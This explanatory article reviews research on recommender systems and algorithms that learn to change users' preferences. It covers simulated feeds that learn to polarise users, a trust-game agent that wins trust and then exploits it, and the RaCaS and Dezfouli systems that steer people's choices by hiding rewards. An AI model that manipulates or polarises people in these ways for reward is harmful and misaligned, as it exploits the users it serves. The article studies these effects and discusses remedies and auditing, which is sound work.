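Companies' predictions about users and experiments on them are both well documented. Google, for example, offers businesses estimates of how likely each visitor to their site or app is to buy something in the next seven days. Platforms also experiment on their users constantly, and Kuaishou's engineers have published an account of how they use the results to decide how to treat each user. The claim that companies also push people towards their forecasts, to make the forecasts look accurate, is inferred from incentives. Shmueli and Tafti consider this likely because so many platforms use reinforcement learning, but they write that they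 don't aim to offer new evidence. Outsiders can't see most of what platforms test, so the lack of a public example is only weak evidence that companies don't do this.

There is also a problem with the incentive itself, because most advertisers buy space, clicks or sales, not forecasts. If an advertiser learns that a customer is about to switch to a rival, it will usually pay to prevent the switch, which would make the prediction wrong. Zuboff's phrase fits better when the advertiser pays only for results, as the bookmaker does. The advertiser then knows what each account will cost, and the app takes the risk that an advert fails. But the app gains from more accounts, so making users more predictable helps it only if that leads more of them to open accounts.

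Competition might limit this power too. In a simple economic model that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, a monopoly has the most power to steer its users, and personalisation increases that power. Two companies with identical services have none, because users lose nothing by switching. Social networks are far from identical, though, since people who leave one can't take their friends and followers with them.

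The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a related claim in *Human Compatible* (2019), but his applies to any system that maximises clicks, even without a market in forecasts. He argues that the better way to maximise clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they already like. A man with broad tastes might click on three of every ten videos, depending on his mood. If his interests narrowed to one subject, he might click on eight. Russell adds that people with more extreme political views tend to click more predictably, so the system could get more clicks by making its users more extreme.

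Predictable users aren't necessarily profitable, since someone who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable and earns the platform nothing. Russell's argument therefore depends on two empirical claims: that people with narrow or extreme tastes click more, and that a system can find a profitable way to change people's tastes. Researchers have studied the second claim mostly with simulated users.

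### Did Amazon make tastes harder to change?

In *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, Rystrøm (2023) tested Zuboff's theory on Amazon's book recommender. He reasoned that if Amazon profits from predictable customers, its recommendations should have made it harder over the years for people to change their tastes. He used a public dataset of about 51 million book ratings that about 15 million people posted between 1998 and 2018.

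Rystrøm's measure, called Barrier-to-Exit, comes from earlier work on film ratings. He gave each customer a score for each category of book, such as thrillers, by adding up their ratings in a given period and weighting each rating by how well the book fits the category. He then calculated the customer's usual range, from two standard deviations below their recent average score to two above it. A customer's taste counts as having changed when their score goes from above this range to below it. Barrier-to-Exit is the sum of the scores in between.

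Suppose a reader's score for thrillers rises above her usual range, is 9, 7 and 4 over the next three quarters, and then falls below the range. Her Barrier-to-Exit is the sum of those three scores, 20. Another reader might make the same change with a Barrier-to-Exit of 10. On this interpretation, the first reader needed twice as much effort to show that she had lost interest.

About 50,000 customers had changed their tastes in this sense. Rystrøm found that Barrier-to-Exit rose by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over the two decades, after allowing for how many books customers rated and for differences between people and between categories. The figure stayed the same when he left out some categories that fitted his statistical model badly.

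The trend is clear, but the data are weak evidence that Amazon caused it, and Rystrøm acknowledges that he has no "smoking gun". They record what people rated, but not what Amazon recommended to them or what they browsed and bought, which probably matter more to its system than ratings do. The 50,000 reviewers are unusually active, and there are few observations from the early years. The measure also leaves out anyone whose score dropped straight from above the range to below it, and these are the people who changed most easily.

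The study also lacks a comparison group of customers who saw no recommendations. Barrier-to-Exit could have risen because reviewing habits changed, or because Amazon became better at finding thrillers for people who like them, which would give those readers less reason to stop reading thrillers. An earlier study of the non-commercial film site MovieLens, which Rystrøm discusses, shows why the comparison matters. The range of films its users encountered narrowed slightly over time, but less for those who followed the recommendations than for those who didn't.

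## How a system can learn to change its users without being told to

Russell's second claim, that a system can find a profitable way to change people's tastes, doesn't depend on anyone at the company wanting this. A system rewarded only for long-run engagement may learn to change tastes because doing so increases total engagement.

Suppose a feed makes 30 recommendations to a woman who clicks on 40% of the political posts she agrees with. If it shows her only those posts, it gets 12 clicks. Now suppose it first shows her ten posts from the other side. She clicks on only 10% of these, but they make her support her own side more strongly, which raises her click rate on posts she agrees with to 75%. The feed then gets one click from the first ten posts and 15 from the other 20, or 16 in total.

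This only works if the system plans far enough ahead. After 18 recommendations, showing her what she liked would still have earned the feed more clicks. Over 30 recommendations, the two plans are equally good when the discount factor γ, which sets how much later rewards count, is about 0.94. Below that, the system does better by leaving her opinions alone.

Researchers call this user tampering: a recommender changes its users' interests or opinions because that earns it more reward later.

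### The path through the user

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) gives the fullest account of user tampering. It uses a causal influence diagram, a drawing of what affects what in a decision problem. Squares stand for decisions, circles for things that depend partly on chance, and diamonds for rewards. An arrow pointing to a decision means that the system has that information when it decides. Any other arrow means that one thing influences another.

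In the simplest diagram of a feed, the system recommends an item based on its record of the user's recent clicks. The user's response updates the record, and the update determines the reward.

Kasirzadeh and Evans show with an example that this diagram leaves something out. Alice and Bob are students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. Alice is therefore more likely than Bob to click on an article about national politics, even though their click records are identical.

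The two researchers therefore add a circle for the interests that the record doesn't capture. One arrow runs from these hidden interests to the next update of the record, because interests affect what people click on. Another runs to them from the previous recommendation, because what people read can change what interests them. This creates a new path:

recommendation → later interests → later clicks → later reward

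The system can gain by using this path if its recommendations can change the user's interests and the changed interests bring more reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans then give two definitions:

- User tampering is *learnable* if the system could increase its expected reward by influencing the user's hidden interests.
- A system *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations had no effect on people's later interests.

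In the example of the 30 recommendations, tampering is learnable because it raises the total from 12 clicks to 16. A particular system exploits tampering if it has learned to show the woman ten posts from the other side for those extra clicks. If the posts had no effect on her, showing her ten of them would bring no extra clicks, so a fully trained system would not do so.

The second definition gives a clear test in a simulation, but nobody can run it on a real feed because it would need people whom recommendations don't influence. The definition is also broad. If a music service plays someone difficult jazz now because she will enjoy more of its catalogue later, that counts as exploiting user tampering, even though she may be delighted with the result.

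### A system that learned to polarise

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a system would learn to tamper in a simulated feed of 30 political posts. For each post, the system chose a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It had five simulated users, who started with these chances of clicking:

| Simulated user | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
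| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

Whenever a left-wing user saw a right-wing post, the simulation multiplied their chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a random factor averaging more than 1, until that chance reached a limit of 75%. It did the reverse for right-wing users and did not change the centrist. The rule simplifies research findings that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more polarised. The woman in the earlier example has the same starting figures as the strong-left user. An average increase of about 6.5% per opposing post would raise her chance of clicking on left-wing posts from 40% to 75% after ten opposing posts.

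The system earned one point per click. Its discount factor was 0.999, so the last post counted almost as much as the first. It had no information about the polarisation rule or the users' hidden probabilities. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained it with Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that estimates the total future reward from each action in each state. They chose this method because it provably converges towards the best policy on a small problem.

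With left-wing users, the system began by showing mostly centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the type of user. In the second quarter of the sequence, it showed mainly right-wing posts, although they got few clicks. In the second half, it switched to left-wing posts and got the extra clicks. It did the opposite with right-wing users. Centrists were shown mostly what they had liked from the start. The same three phases appeared with simulated users that weren't used in training.

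The researchers also tried a simpler rule, which showed random posts for the first third of the sequence and then only posts from whichever source had earned the most clicks per post. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training kept converging on the tampering policy even though this safer rule earned a similar number of clicks. But about three of the ten random posts would have come from the opposing side, so the simpler rule also polarised people slightly by accident. The comparison therefore doesn't show exactly how much the system gained by tampering.

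### When the operator rewards the change

Nobody told the system in that simulation to polarise users. In a master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) tested what happens when a recommender is given that goal. This setup is closer to the hypothetical recommender, whose operator chooses the result.

Sparr placed each simulated user's political belief on a line from −1 (left) to 1 (right). A post near a user's view pulled the user towards it, while a distant one pushed the user away. Users who saw too many posts they didn't click on eventually left. Sparr tested three recommender systems, each on 1,000 users with up to 500 recommendations per user. The first system got a point for every click, the second only for clicks on far-left or far-right posts, and the third only for clicks on moderate posts.

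| System | Posts clicked | Users who left |
|---|---|---|
| Random posts | 17% | 100% |
| Rewarded for any click | 60% | 15% |
| Rewarded for clicks on extreme posts | 59% | 18% |
| Rewarded for clicks on moderate posts | 51% | 23% |

The system rewarded for extreme clicks moved users to around −0.8 or 0.8. It typically started moderate users on posts close to their own views, which built their trust in the platform, and then moved on to extreme ones. It was least effective with users in the centre, about half of whom left the platform. Polarising users reduced clicks by only one percentage point overall and increased departures by three. An operator that earned a fee for each converted user could easily accept losses of that size.

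The system rewarded for any click had essentially the same aim as Kasirzadeh and Evans's but behaved quite differently. It avoided extreme posts and gathered users' views around −0.5 and 0.25. This is probably because, under Sparr's rules, a user's chance of clicking depended on how close a post was to their own view. A moderate user shown well-chosen posts clicked as often as an extreme one, so the system had little to gain by making anyone more extreme. Russell's other claim, that people with extreme or narrow tastes click more, didn't hold for these simulated users.

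### Estimating the change before launch

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that operators should estimate how a new recommender would change its users before they launch it. They focus on preference shifts, which are changes in what people like or want. Their method uses the records that a feed already keeps:

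1. Collect the lists that earlier recommenders showed people and the items they chose.
2. Train a model to infer a user's current tastes from their history. The model does well if the tastes it infers explain the user's next choice.
3. Have the new recommender pick a list for a simulated user, let the model predict what the user chooses, and add both to the history. Repeat this to see where the user's tastes go.

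Carroll and colleagues don't try to define a bad shift. They pick a few shifts they are willing to trust, which they call "safe shifts", and measure how far a recommender departs from them. In one, the user's tastes simply stay as they were at the start. In the other, they develop as they would if the feed showed items at random, which is meant to approximate having no recommender at all. The measure is:

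distance = Σ (value of the chosen item to the user now − value of the same item to the user after a safe shift)

Suppose a feed leads a man to choose ten betting clips, and he now values each at 0.8. If he would have valued each at 0.3 without the feed's influence, the distance is 10 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 5. If he would have valued them just as much anyway, the distance is zero.

The researchers tested this on simulated users whose choices were easier to predict when they had certain tastes, so a system could gain by moving them towards those tastes. The table gives the average total value of the items users chose, judged by three sets of tastes.

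| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts only the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for unsafe shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning produced the most engagement by leading people to items they would originally have considered slightly worse than nothing. Its distance from their original tastes was 7.57, compared with 3.72 for the short-sighted recommender, which pushed people the same way but less strongly. The penalty removed most of the effect.

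The loss of engagement was about 30%, though Carroll and colleagues describe it as slight. Kuaishou thought it worth deploying a system that raised time in the app by less than 0.1%, so a commercial platform would be very unlikely to accept a 30% loss.

Those figures come from tests in which the researchers could see the simulated users' true tastes. When they had to rely on the model's estimates, it still ranked the recommenders correctly but overrated the worst one. It estimated the value of that recommender's items, judged by users' original tastes, at 1.28 instead of −0.08.

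### A long horizon that nobody set

A recommender can learn to change its users despite the obvious safeguard of setting the discount factor γ to 0, which makes it count only the next click. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) show how this can happen in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean an algorithm changing the data it will later receive. A feed can do this by changing what its users like, or by changing who uses it, for instance if moderate readers leave and extreme ones stay.

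Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if a system behaves as though it weren't there, and "revealed" if training would lead the system to act on it. They tested when incentives are revealed with a small game, in which a learner either cooperates or defects in each round. Its reward also depends on what it did in the previous round:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
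| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but reduces the next round's reward by 1. A learner trained to maximise only the current reward should therefore defect every time, and ordinary learners of this kind did. The researchers then trained many of them side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. In large groups, the learners often ended up cooperating. Each was still trained only on its current reward, but those that happened to cooperate scored better because of their own earlier cooperation, so the process copied them.

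Krueger and colleagues built a simulated news feed in which showing readers an article made them more interested in its topic, and readers who liked the top article came back more often. Several learners were trained to predict clicks. Copying the best ones made the predictions accurate sooner, but readers' interests also drifted further and faster. This happened only among learners that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly, which suggests that stronger systems are more likely to find the incentive to change their users.

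Retraining a recommender and choosing between versions by A/B test could have the same effect if staff judge each version by how many users are active a month later. Krueger and colleagues didn't test this on a real feed, so it remains an analogy.

There is evidence that retraining can make a brief change in behaviour last. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment with a temporary campaign that a platform ran for the public good. The recommender learned from how people behaved during the campaign and changed what it showed them, which left the platform more engaging after the campaign ended. People had designed the campaign, and the recommender only prolonged its effects.

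### From simulations to feeds in use

All these simulated people changed according to rules that the researchers wrote. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate preferences, and Krueger and colleagues say that shifts happen in their feed "by construction". The polarisation rule is also debatable. Sparr notes that exposure to opposing views has been linked to less hostility between the two sides, which is another kind of polarisation. The simulations show that training can find a profitable way to change people if one exists, but finding out whether one exists for real people requires experiments on them.

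Real systems also tend to look less far ahead. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a reinforcement learning system that engineers at the image-sharing service Pinterest tested on a video feed with 40 million users. It increased the number of videos people watched by 8.85%, and the number they watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81%, compared with a recommender that optimised only for the next response. The engineers found no change in the diversity of its recommendations.

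Those are large gains, but the system counted rewards only until the end of a visit. It used a discount factor of 0.75, so a click ten items ahead was worth less than 6% of an immediate click. With that discount, tampering in the example of the 30 recommendations would score 0.55, compared with 1.6 for leaving the woman alone.

This system was trained on simulated users, built from Pinterest's existing prediction model, whose long-term interests stayed fixed during a visit. It could therefore learn how one video affects the response to the next, but not how to give someone a lasting new interest.

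Other companies are trying to count rewards over longer periods. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) explain that this is difficult because data on whether people come back is sparse and arrives late, and it is hard to tell which recommendation brought someone back. Their team at Pinterest therefore looked for behaviour during a visit that predicts later visits. They studied people who had been active on at most one day a week and then became active on at least three. Saving images and exploring topics in depth predicted this change, while skimming a lot of material often did not.

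Pinterest now rewards such behaviour in its home feed, search, related images and notifications. In one test, the number of people active each week rose by 0.1%. Another new reward applies when someone engages with an item unlike any of their established interests. With this reward, the share of weekly users who engaged with two or more "use cases", Pinterest's term for areas of interest, rose by 0.18%.

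At least one large feed's algorithm is now rewarded for getting people to engage with new subjects. The data can't show whether it gives people new interests or uncovers ones they already had. Either way, it broadens what they look at, rather than narrowing it as Russell feared.

*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes another test at Pinterest, which trained a recommender to predict, up to a week ahead, whether people would return to images they had saved. Over two months, with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on revisited images rose by 0.95% to 1.42%.

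Kuaishou has used reinforcement learning to increase the long-run value of relationships between viewers and video creators. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021% in a test on a fifth of its users. The company had earlier used the same system to increase revenue from a live-streaming feed. A system rewarded for revenue is closer to the hypothetical recommender than one rewarded for clicks, although revenue in general isn't a particular act the operator wants users to perform.

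These systems have some of the conditions for user tampering, including long-term rewards and constant feedback. But none of the studies tested whether a recommender had gained by changing what people like. Higher retention doesn't show that it had, since people may also come back because the feed has become better at finding what they already wanted.

### Technical remedies

One approach is to remove the system's incentive to change people. Rewarding it only for short-term results does this, but choosing between versions of the system by their long-term results can bring the incentive back. Krueger and colleagues tried moving each learner to a different copy of its environment at every step, so that any change it caused would benefit another learner. This worked in the game but not in the simulated news feed.

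Kasirzadeh and Evans considered remedies for a related problem called reward tampering, in which a system changes how its own performance is scored. Most of these don't apply to a feed, because it changes the user while its clicks are still scored the same way. One that might work in principle is to reward the feed for the clicks that a model of the user's original tastes predicts, instead of the clicks it actually gets. The feed would then gain nothing by changing her tastes. But if she became interested in politics for her own reasons, the feed would still treat her as uninterested.

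Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest combining several models, with reinforcement learning only in those that represent other parties, such as people who make videos. This may just move the problem to those models, since a video maker also gains if the feed teaches people to like that maker's videos.

A system can change people as a side effect, even when it has no reason to change them. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) analysed a recommender built on the assumption that users' tastes are fixed, when in fact they drift towards whatever it shows them. The more the recommender stuck to what had already worked, the more it could polarise its users.

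Carroll and colleagues' penalty has the advantage of directly targeting changes in users' tastes. But it relies on an assumption about how people's tastes lead to their choices, and a random feed is a strange model of how tastes develop naturally. It also penalises changes that people would welcome.

Remedies of this kind can also cost the operator money. Mollabagher (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, models people who sometimes ignore recommendations to protect their own opinions. Under certain conditions, these users prefer a recommender that adapts to limit the drift in their opinions. They also consume less with it, which is bad for a company that earns money from viewing. The operator of the betting feed would have even less reason to adopt such a recommender, since the bookmaker is paying the operator to change what people do.

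Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that causal analysis alone can't separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. A system also needs to know people's meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences. Someone who enjoys betting clips may wish he didn't, while someone who dislikes mushrooms may wish he liked them and might welcome a feed that changed his taste.

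*Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that clicks are a poor guide to how users want to behave. It cites an experiment on digital addiction in which 78% of participants set binding limits for themselves and were still using them in the final weeks.

Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender predict how an item would change someone's preferences and ask for permission before showing it. It could also show people the preferences it has inferred and let them correct them. The first proposal needs reliable predictions of how real people will change, and Carroll and colleagues have tested their method for predicting such changes only on simulated users.

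Ashton and Franklin also acknowledge that a recommender could get round the question by changing the user's meta-preferences first. The football fan's feed might persuade him over a month that betting is a skill worth having, and only then ask whether he wants to become more interested in betting.

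## Experiments that steered people towards a chosen option

A few experiments have tested on real people whether an algorithm can produce a behaviour its designer picked in advance. In most of them, people chose repeatedly between two buttons while an algorithm controlled when each button gave a reward. This task is far simpler than a recommendation feed, but it lets researchers measure the steering precisely.

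### Practising on a model of people

A system that learns by trial and error needs far more practice than volunteers can give it. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, got round this by letting the system practise on a model of people. Their method has three steps:

1. Record people doing a task while nobody tries to steer them, and train a small neural network to predict each person's next choice.
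2. Freeze that network and train a second system, by reinforcement learning, to steer it. The second system controls the rewards or what appears on the screen, and it scores points when the network does what the researchers want.
3. Use the second system on new people. The first network now makes no choices of its own. It only keeps track of what each person has done, which the second system can use to decide its next move.

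The first network is a recurrent neural network, meaning that it keeps a running summary of the past, here at most ten numbers, and updates it after every choice. From the summary it calculates a probability for each possible next choice. Training makes the following total as small as possible:

loss = −Σ log(probability the network gave to what the person actually did)

A person's choice adds 0.22 to the total if the network gave it a probability of 0.8, and 1.61 if the network gave it 0.2. The total therefore grows most when the network gives a high probability to an option the person didn't choose.

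The researchers trained versions of the second system for up to 900,000 rounds for the two-button task. Pinterest's engineers similarly trained their video recommender on simulated users. An operator with a large feed already has the records needed for the first step.

### Two buttons with 25 rewards each

In the first experiment, people chose 100 times between a square on the left and one on the right. A smiley face meant they had earned a cent, and a sad face meant they had earned nothing. Before each choice, the system assigned a reward to one square, both or neither. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't simply pay people for choosing the target.

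Dezfouli and colleagues trained the predicting network on records of 484 people, then tested the steering system on 157 others recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. These people chose the target square 70% of the time on average, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards. The network had chosen it slightly more often, 76.4% of the time, perhaps because the two groups differed.

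People saw only the result for the square they picked, and the system exploited this. Suppose a woman has a 90% chance of choosing the target next. She then has only a 10% chance of finding a reward behind the other square. If the system places ten rewards there at moments like this, it uses up ten of the 25, and she finds one on average.

The researchers ran simulations to see how the system created such moments. It first rewarded choices of the target several times in a row. Once the simulated person had settled on the target, the system rewarded it less often, which saved rewards for later, and used up the other square's rewards while the person wasn't choosing that square. If the person tried the other square, the system briefly rewarded the target more often. Some simulated people tended to go straight back to the target after trying the other square without reward, so the system put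 a reward behind the other square just as they left it.

These tactics depended on a good model of the person. The researchers also trained a version to steer simple learning programs, which chose its target 73.4% of the time. With the network trained on people, that version's success rate fell to 58.1%. The version designed for people reached only 55.2% on the programs.

### Causing mistakes and winning trust

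The second experiment tested whether the method could cause people to make mistakes. Participants saw 350 shapes, one after another. They had to press the space bar for a common shape, such as an orange circle, which made up 90% of the shapes, and do nothing for a rare one, such as a blue triangle. The system could change only the order of the shapes, and it had no information about how the current participant was doing.

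The researchers trained the network on 770 people who saw the shapes in random order and made an average of 9.5 errors. The 139 people who saw the system's order averaged 11.7 errors, or 23% more. Both averages exclude anyone who made 32 or more errors. The system put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to press by mistake. It still spread them out, probably because a cluster of rare shapes would have made people more alert.

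The third experiment was a ten-round trust game. In each round, an "investor" received 20 units of money and could send any part of it to a "trustee". The experimenter tripled whatever the investor sent, and the trustee decided how much to give back. People played the investor, and the system played the trustee and could return 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

The researchers first had 232 people play against a trustee that returned random shares. People generally invested more after a generous repayment. The researchers used records of these games to train two systems, one to earn as much as possible and the other to make the two players' total earnings equal.

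The selfish system played 209 people and earned significantly more than the random trustee or the fair system. It won people's trust with high repayments, then cut the repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. When someone invested very little early on, it sent back up to 75% to encourage them. Sparr's simulated recommender built trust in a similar way before showing moderate users extreme posts.

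The fair system played with 155 people and left a smaller gap between the players' earnings than the other two trustees did. If an investor sends 10 of her 20 units, the trustee receives 30, and returning a third of that leaves both players with 20. But if she sends only 4, she keeps 16 and the trustee gets 12, so she is ahead even if the trustee returns nothing. The system could therefore equalise earnings only by first getting people to invest more.

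The two systems used the same method and the same records of human behaviour. They differed only in their reward, as do the betting feed and an ordinary feed.

### The Choice Engineering Competition

The two-button task came from a contest that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. "Choice architecture" is the established term for using psychological principles, such as the strong effect of first impressions, to influence decisions. Dan and Loewenstein coined "choice engineering" for doing this with mathematical models, which also predict the size of each effect. They invited researchers to use either approach to draw people towards one of two options. Each person would make 100 choices, and each option would have 25 rewards.

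The contest had two tracks. In the static track, entrants fixed the whole sequence of rewards in advance, so everyone who tested an entry got the same sequence. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible sequences. In the dynamic track, entrants submitted a program that could respond to each person's choices as they made them.

Dan and Loewenstein first tested static and dynamic schedules on a simulated person who followed Q-learning, the simple form of reinforcement learning that Kasirzadeh and Evans used for their recommender. When a schedule put all the target's rewards first and all the other option's rewards last, the simulated person chose the target 55% of the time. With a correct model of the simulated person, the best static schedule they found raised this to 64%, and a dynamic one raised it to 70%. Schedules designed for a different model of choice reached only 53% and 52%, less than the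 schedule that simply put the target's rewards first.

The organisers then tested the entries on 3,521 people from Mechanical Turk. The algorithm that led people to choose the target most often was RaCaS ("Regularity as Carrot and Stick"), which Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. The 262 participants who were tested with it chose the target 69.8% of the time. The team had entered two slightly different versions, with rates of 70.4% and 69.2%.

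The idea came from trying out earlier schedules on colleagues, according to *Behind RaCaS*, the team's own account of the contest. The colleagues kept remarking that they had worked out the logic. The team guessed that people like finding a pattern and seeing it confirmed, even when it earns them nothing extra. RaCaS therefore made the target pay at regular intervals, which changed as the session went on:

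| Choices | When the target paid |
|---|---|
| 1–11 | Every second press |
| 12–25 | Every third press |
| 26–40 | Every fourth press |
| 41–60 | Every fifth press |
| 61–80 | Every fourth press |
| 81–100 | Every third press |

The pattern stopped if the person tried the other side and restarted once they had gone back to the target for a while. Ten unrewarded presses in a row triggered an easier pattern.

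RaCaS placed most of the other button's rewards on turns when the target button was also about to pay. Suppose a man has noticed that every fourth press of the target button earns a cent. After three presses without a reward, he is almost certain to press it again. The algorithm puts a reward behind both buttons, so he collects the one he expected and never learns about the other. RaCaS placed any rewards still left for the other button in the final choices of the session.

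About three-quarters of the rewards people found came from the target button. This made the other button look worse than it was, so people tried it less, which made its rewards easier to hide.

RaCaS participants earned an average of about 25 cents in rewards, no more than they would have earned by pressing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly found an average of 28 rewards, compared with 24.6 for everyone else. Under the competing algorithms, the same two groups found 30.6 and 28.6. So the steering seems to have cost people three or four cents each, although those who divided their choices more evenly may also have differed in other ways.

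It is less clear that the pattern itself attracted people. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether people chose the target option because they liked predictability, felt in control or disliked risk. RaCaS also hid the other side's rewards, which could have produced much of the effect without any pattern. The system that Dezfouli and colleagues trained hid rewards too, and it did just as well although nobody had designed it around regularity.

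### Two papers, two lessons

In the organisers' main paper, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) conclude that choice engineering, which uses mathematical models, was the most successful way to shape behaviour in the task. The schedule behind this conclusion used CATIE (contingent average, trend, inertia and exploration), a model Plonsky had developed with Ido Erev. Roughly, the model assumes that people go by what happened in similar situations before, follow recent trends, repeat their last choice and sometimes try something else. Hebrew University's statement about the research, *Beyond intuition* (2025), reports that this schedule significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning or on intuition alone.

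Shani-Narkiss and colleagues draw almost the opposite lesson and argue that researchers should keep exploring psychological influences even when no formal model covers them, because RaCaS began as an intuition about what people enjoy and beat every other entry in either track.

The two papers rely on results from different tracks. The CATIE schedule was static, while RaCaS could adapt to each person. The table also includes the RaCaS team's best static schedule and the separate experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues on the same task.

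| Schedule | Basis | Adapts to the person | Choices of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATIE schedule | Mathematical model | No | About 65% |
| RaCaS team's static schedule | Psychological principles | No | About 64% |
| RaCaS | Psychological principles | Yes | 69.8% |
| Dezfouli and colleagues' system | Neural network | Yes | 70% |

The figure for CATIE is an estimate based on the gap of about five percentage points that Shani-Narkiss and colleagues found between RaCaS and the best static schedule. Their own static schedule relied on first impressions and on the idea that people rarely switch right after a reward. *Behind RaCaS* reports that that schedule's result did not differ significantly from the winner's. Hebrew University's claim can still be right if it refers to the intuitive schedules as a group.

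In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, the ability to adapt added six points on its own. When the psychological and modelling approaches had the same information about people, they finished within about a point of each other, though the last row of the table comes from a different group of participants. Responding to each person, which feeds do constantly, made more difference than the choice between a model and a psychological principle, so RaCaS's lead over the CATIE schedule doesn't show that psychology beats modelling.

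### Looking for steering in the logs

If steering changes how people respond to rewards, an auditor might be able to detect it from a record of their behaviour. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper, proposes fitting a very small recurrent network to each person's choices, with a running summary of only four numbers. The next step is to look for the network's fixed points, where a person's preference would settle if the same thing kept happening, such as choosing one button and never getting a reward.

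On the two-button task, that fixed point was −0.24 in ordinary play and +1.11 under steering. These are log-odds, where zero means no preference, so they correspond to probabilities of about 44% and 75%. On this reading, steered people would keep favouring a button that had stopped giving rewards. In a task like the one with the rare shapes, the fixed point for holding back also changed sign.

George and colleagues suggest that an auditor calculate each user's fixed point from a platform's logs and flag anyone who drifts outside the normal range. They found that people's behaviour before the steering predicted how far it would move them, with a correlation of −0.60. The 36% who resisted had been close to indifferent between the options at the start. Data on earlier behaviour could therefore help an auditor identify people at risk or help an operator decide whom to steer.

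Applying the method to a feed would be much harder. The auditor would need the operator's logs, as well as records of unsteered people to define the normal range. A feed has millions of items instead of two buttons, so it isn't obvious which fixed point to calculate. People's preferences also shift for innocent reasons, such as a new football season. A flag would show that someone's behaviour had changed unusually, but not that the operator had intended the change.

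### From two buttons to a feed

The participants in these experiments had almost nothing at stake. In the two-button task, they got 40 cents for taking part and a cent for each reward they found. Apart from these rewards, they had no reason to care which button they pressed. Someone deciding whether to open a betting account may have strong views about gambling and could lose more money.

Raising the share of people who choose the target button from 50% to 70% multiplies the odds by about 2.3. The betting feed has to multiply the odds by only 1.6 to raise the share of users who open an account from 0.5% to 0.8%. But it has to overcome whatever has kept the other 99.5% from betting, and people in the lab had no such resistance to the target button. The lab sessions were also short, and the researchers didn't test whether people still preferred the target button afterwards.

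The algorithms in the two-button task controlled the rewards. A video feed controls what people see but can only predict what they will enjoy. It could imitate the tactic by following each betting clip with the kind of football clip a viewer likes best, though some of those clips would disappoint. The experiment with the shapes is closer to a feed because the system could change only the order in which people saw them. It caused about two extra mistakes in 350 responses.

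Research on nudges covers more realistic decisions, such as those about food, health and money. A 2022 meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 results from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. By comparison, the effect of RaCaS on its participants' choices was 1.16 standard deviations.

However, studies that find no effect are less likely to be published, so the average of the published results is too high. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected for this, and the average fell to 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about efforts to change behaviour that affects the climate.

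The corrected average effect was practically zero for nudges that give people information or help them carry out a decision. The evidence was inconclusive for nudges that alter the structure of a choice, for instance by changing what happens if someone does nothing, as autoplay does. The estimate for these was 0.12, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.43.

Some nudges can also work even when the average effect is near zero. Maier and colleagues found that the effects varied in almost every field they examined. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, puts the standard deviation of the true effects at about 0.3 under Maier and colleagues' model. If the effects follow a bell curve around 0.04, roughly one nudge in five has an effect larger than 0.3, while many others backfire. Replication Index doubts that the effects follow a bell curve, because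 91% of the published estimates are positive. It argues that most nudges may do very little and a smaller number may have moderate or large effects.

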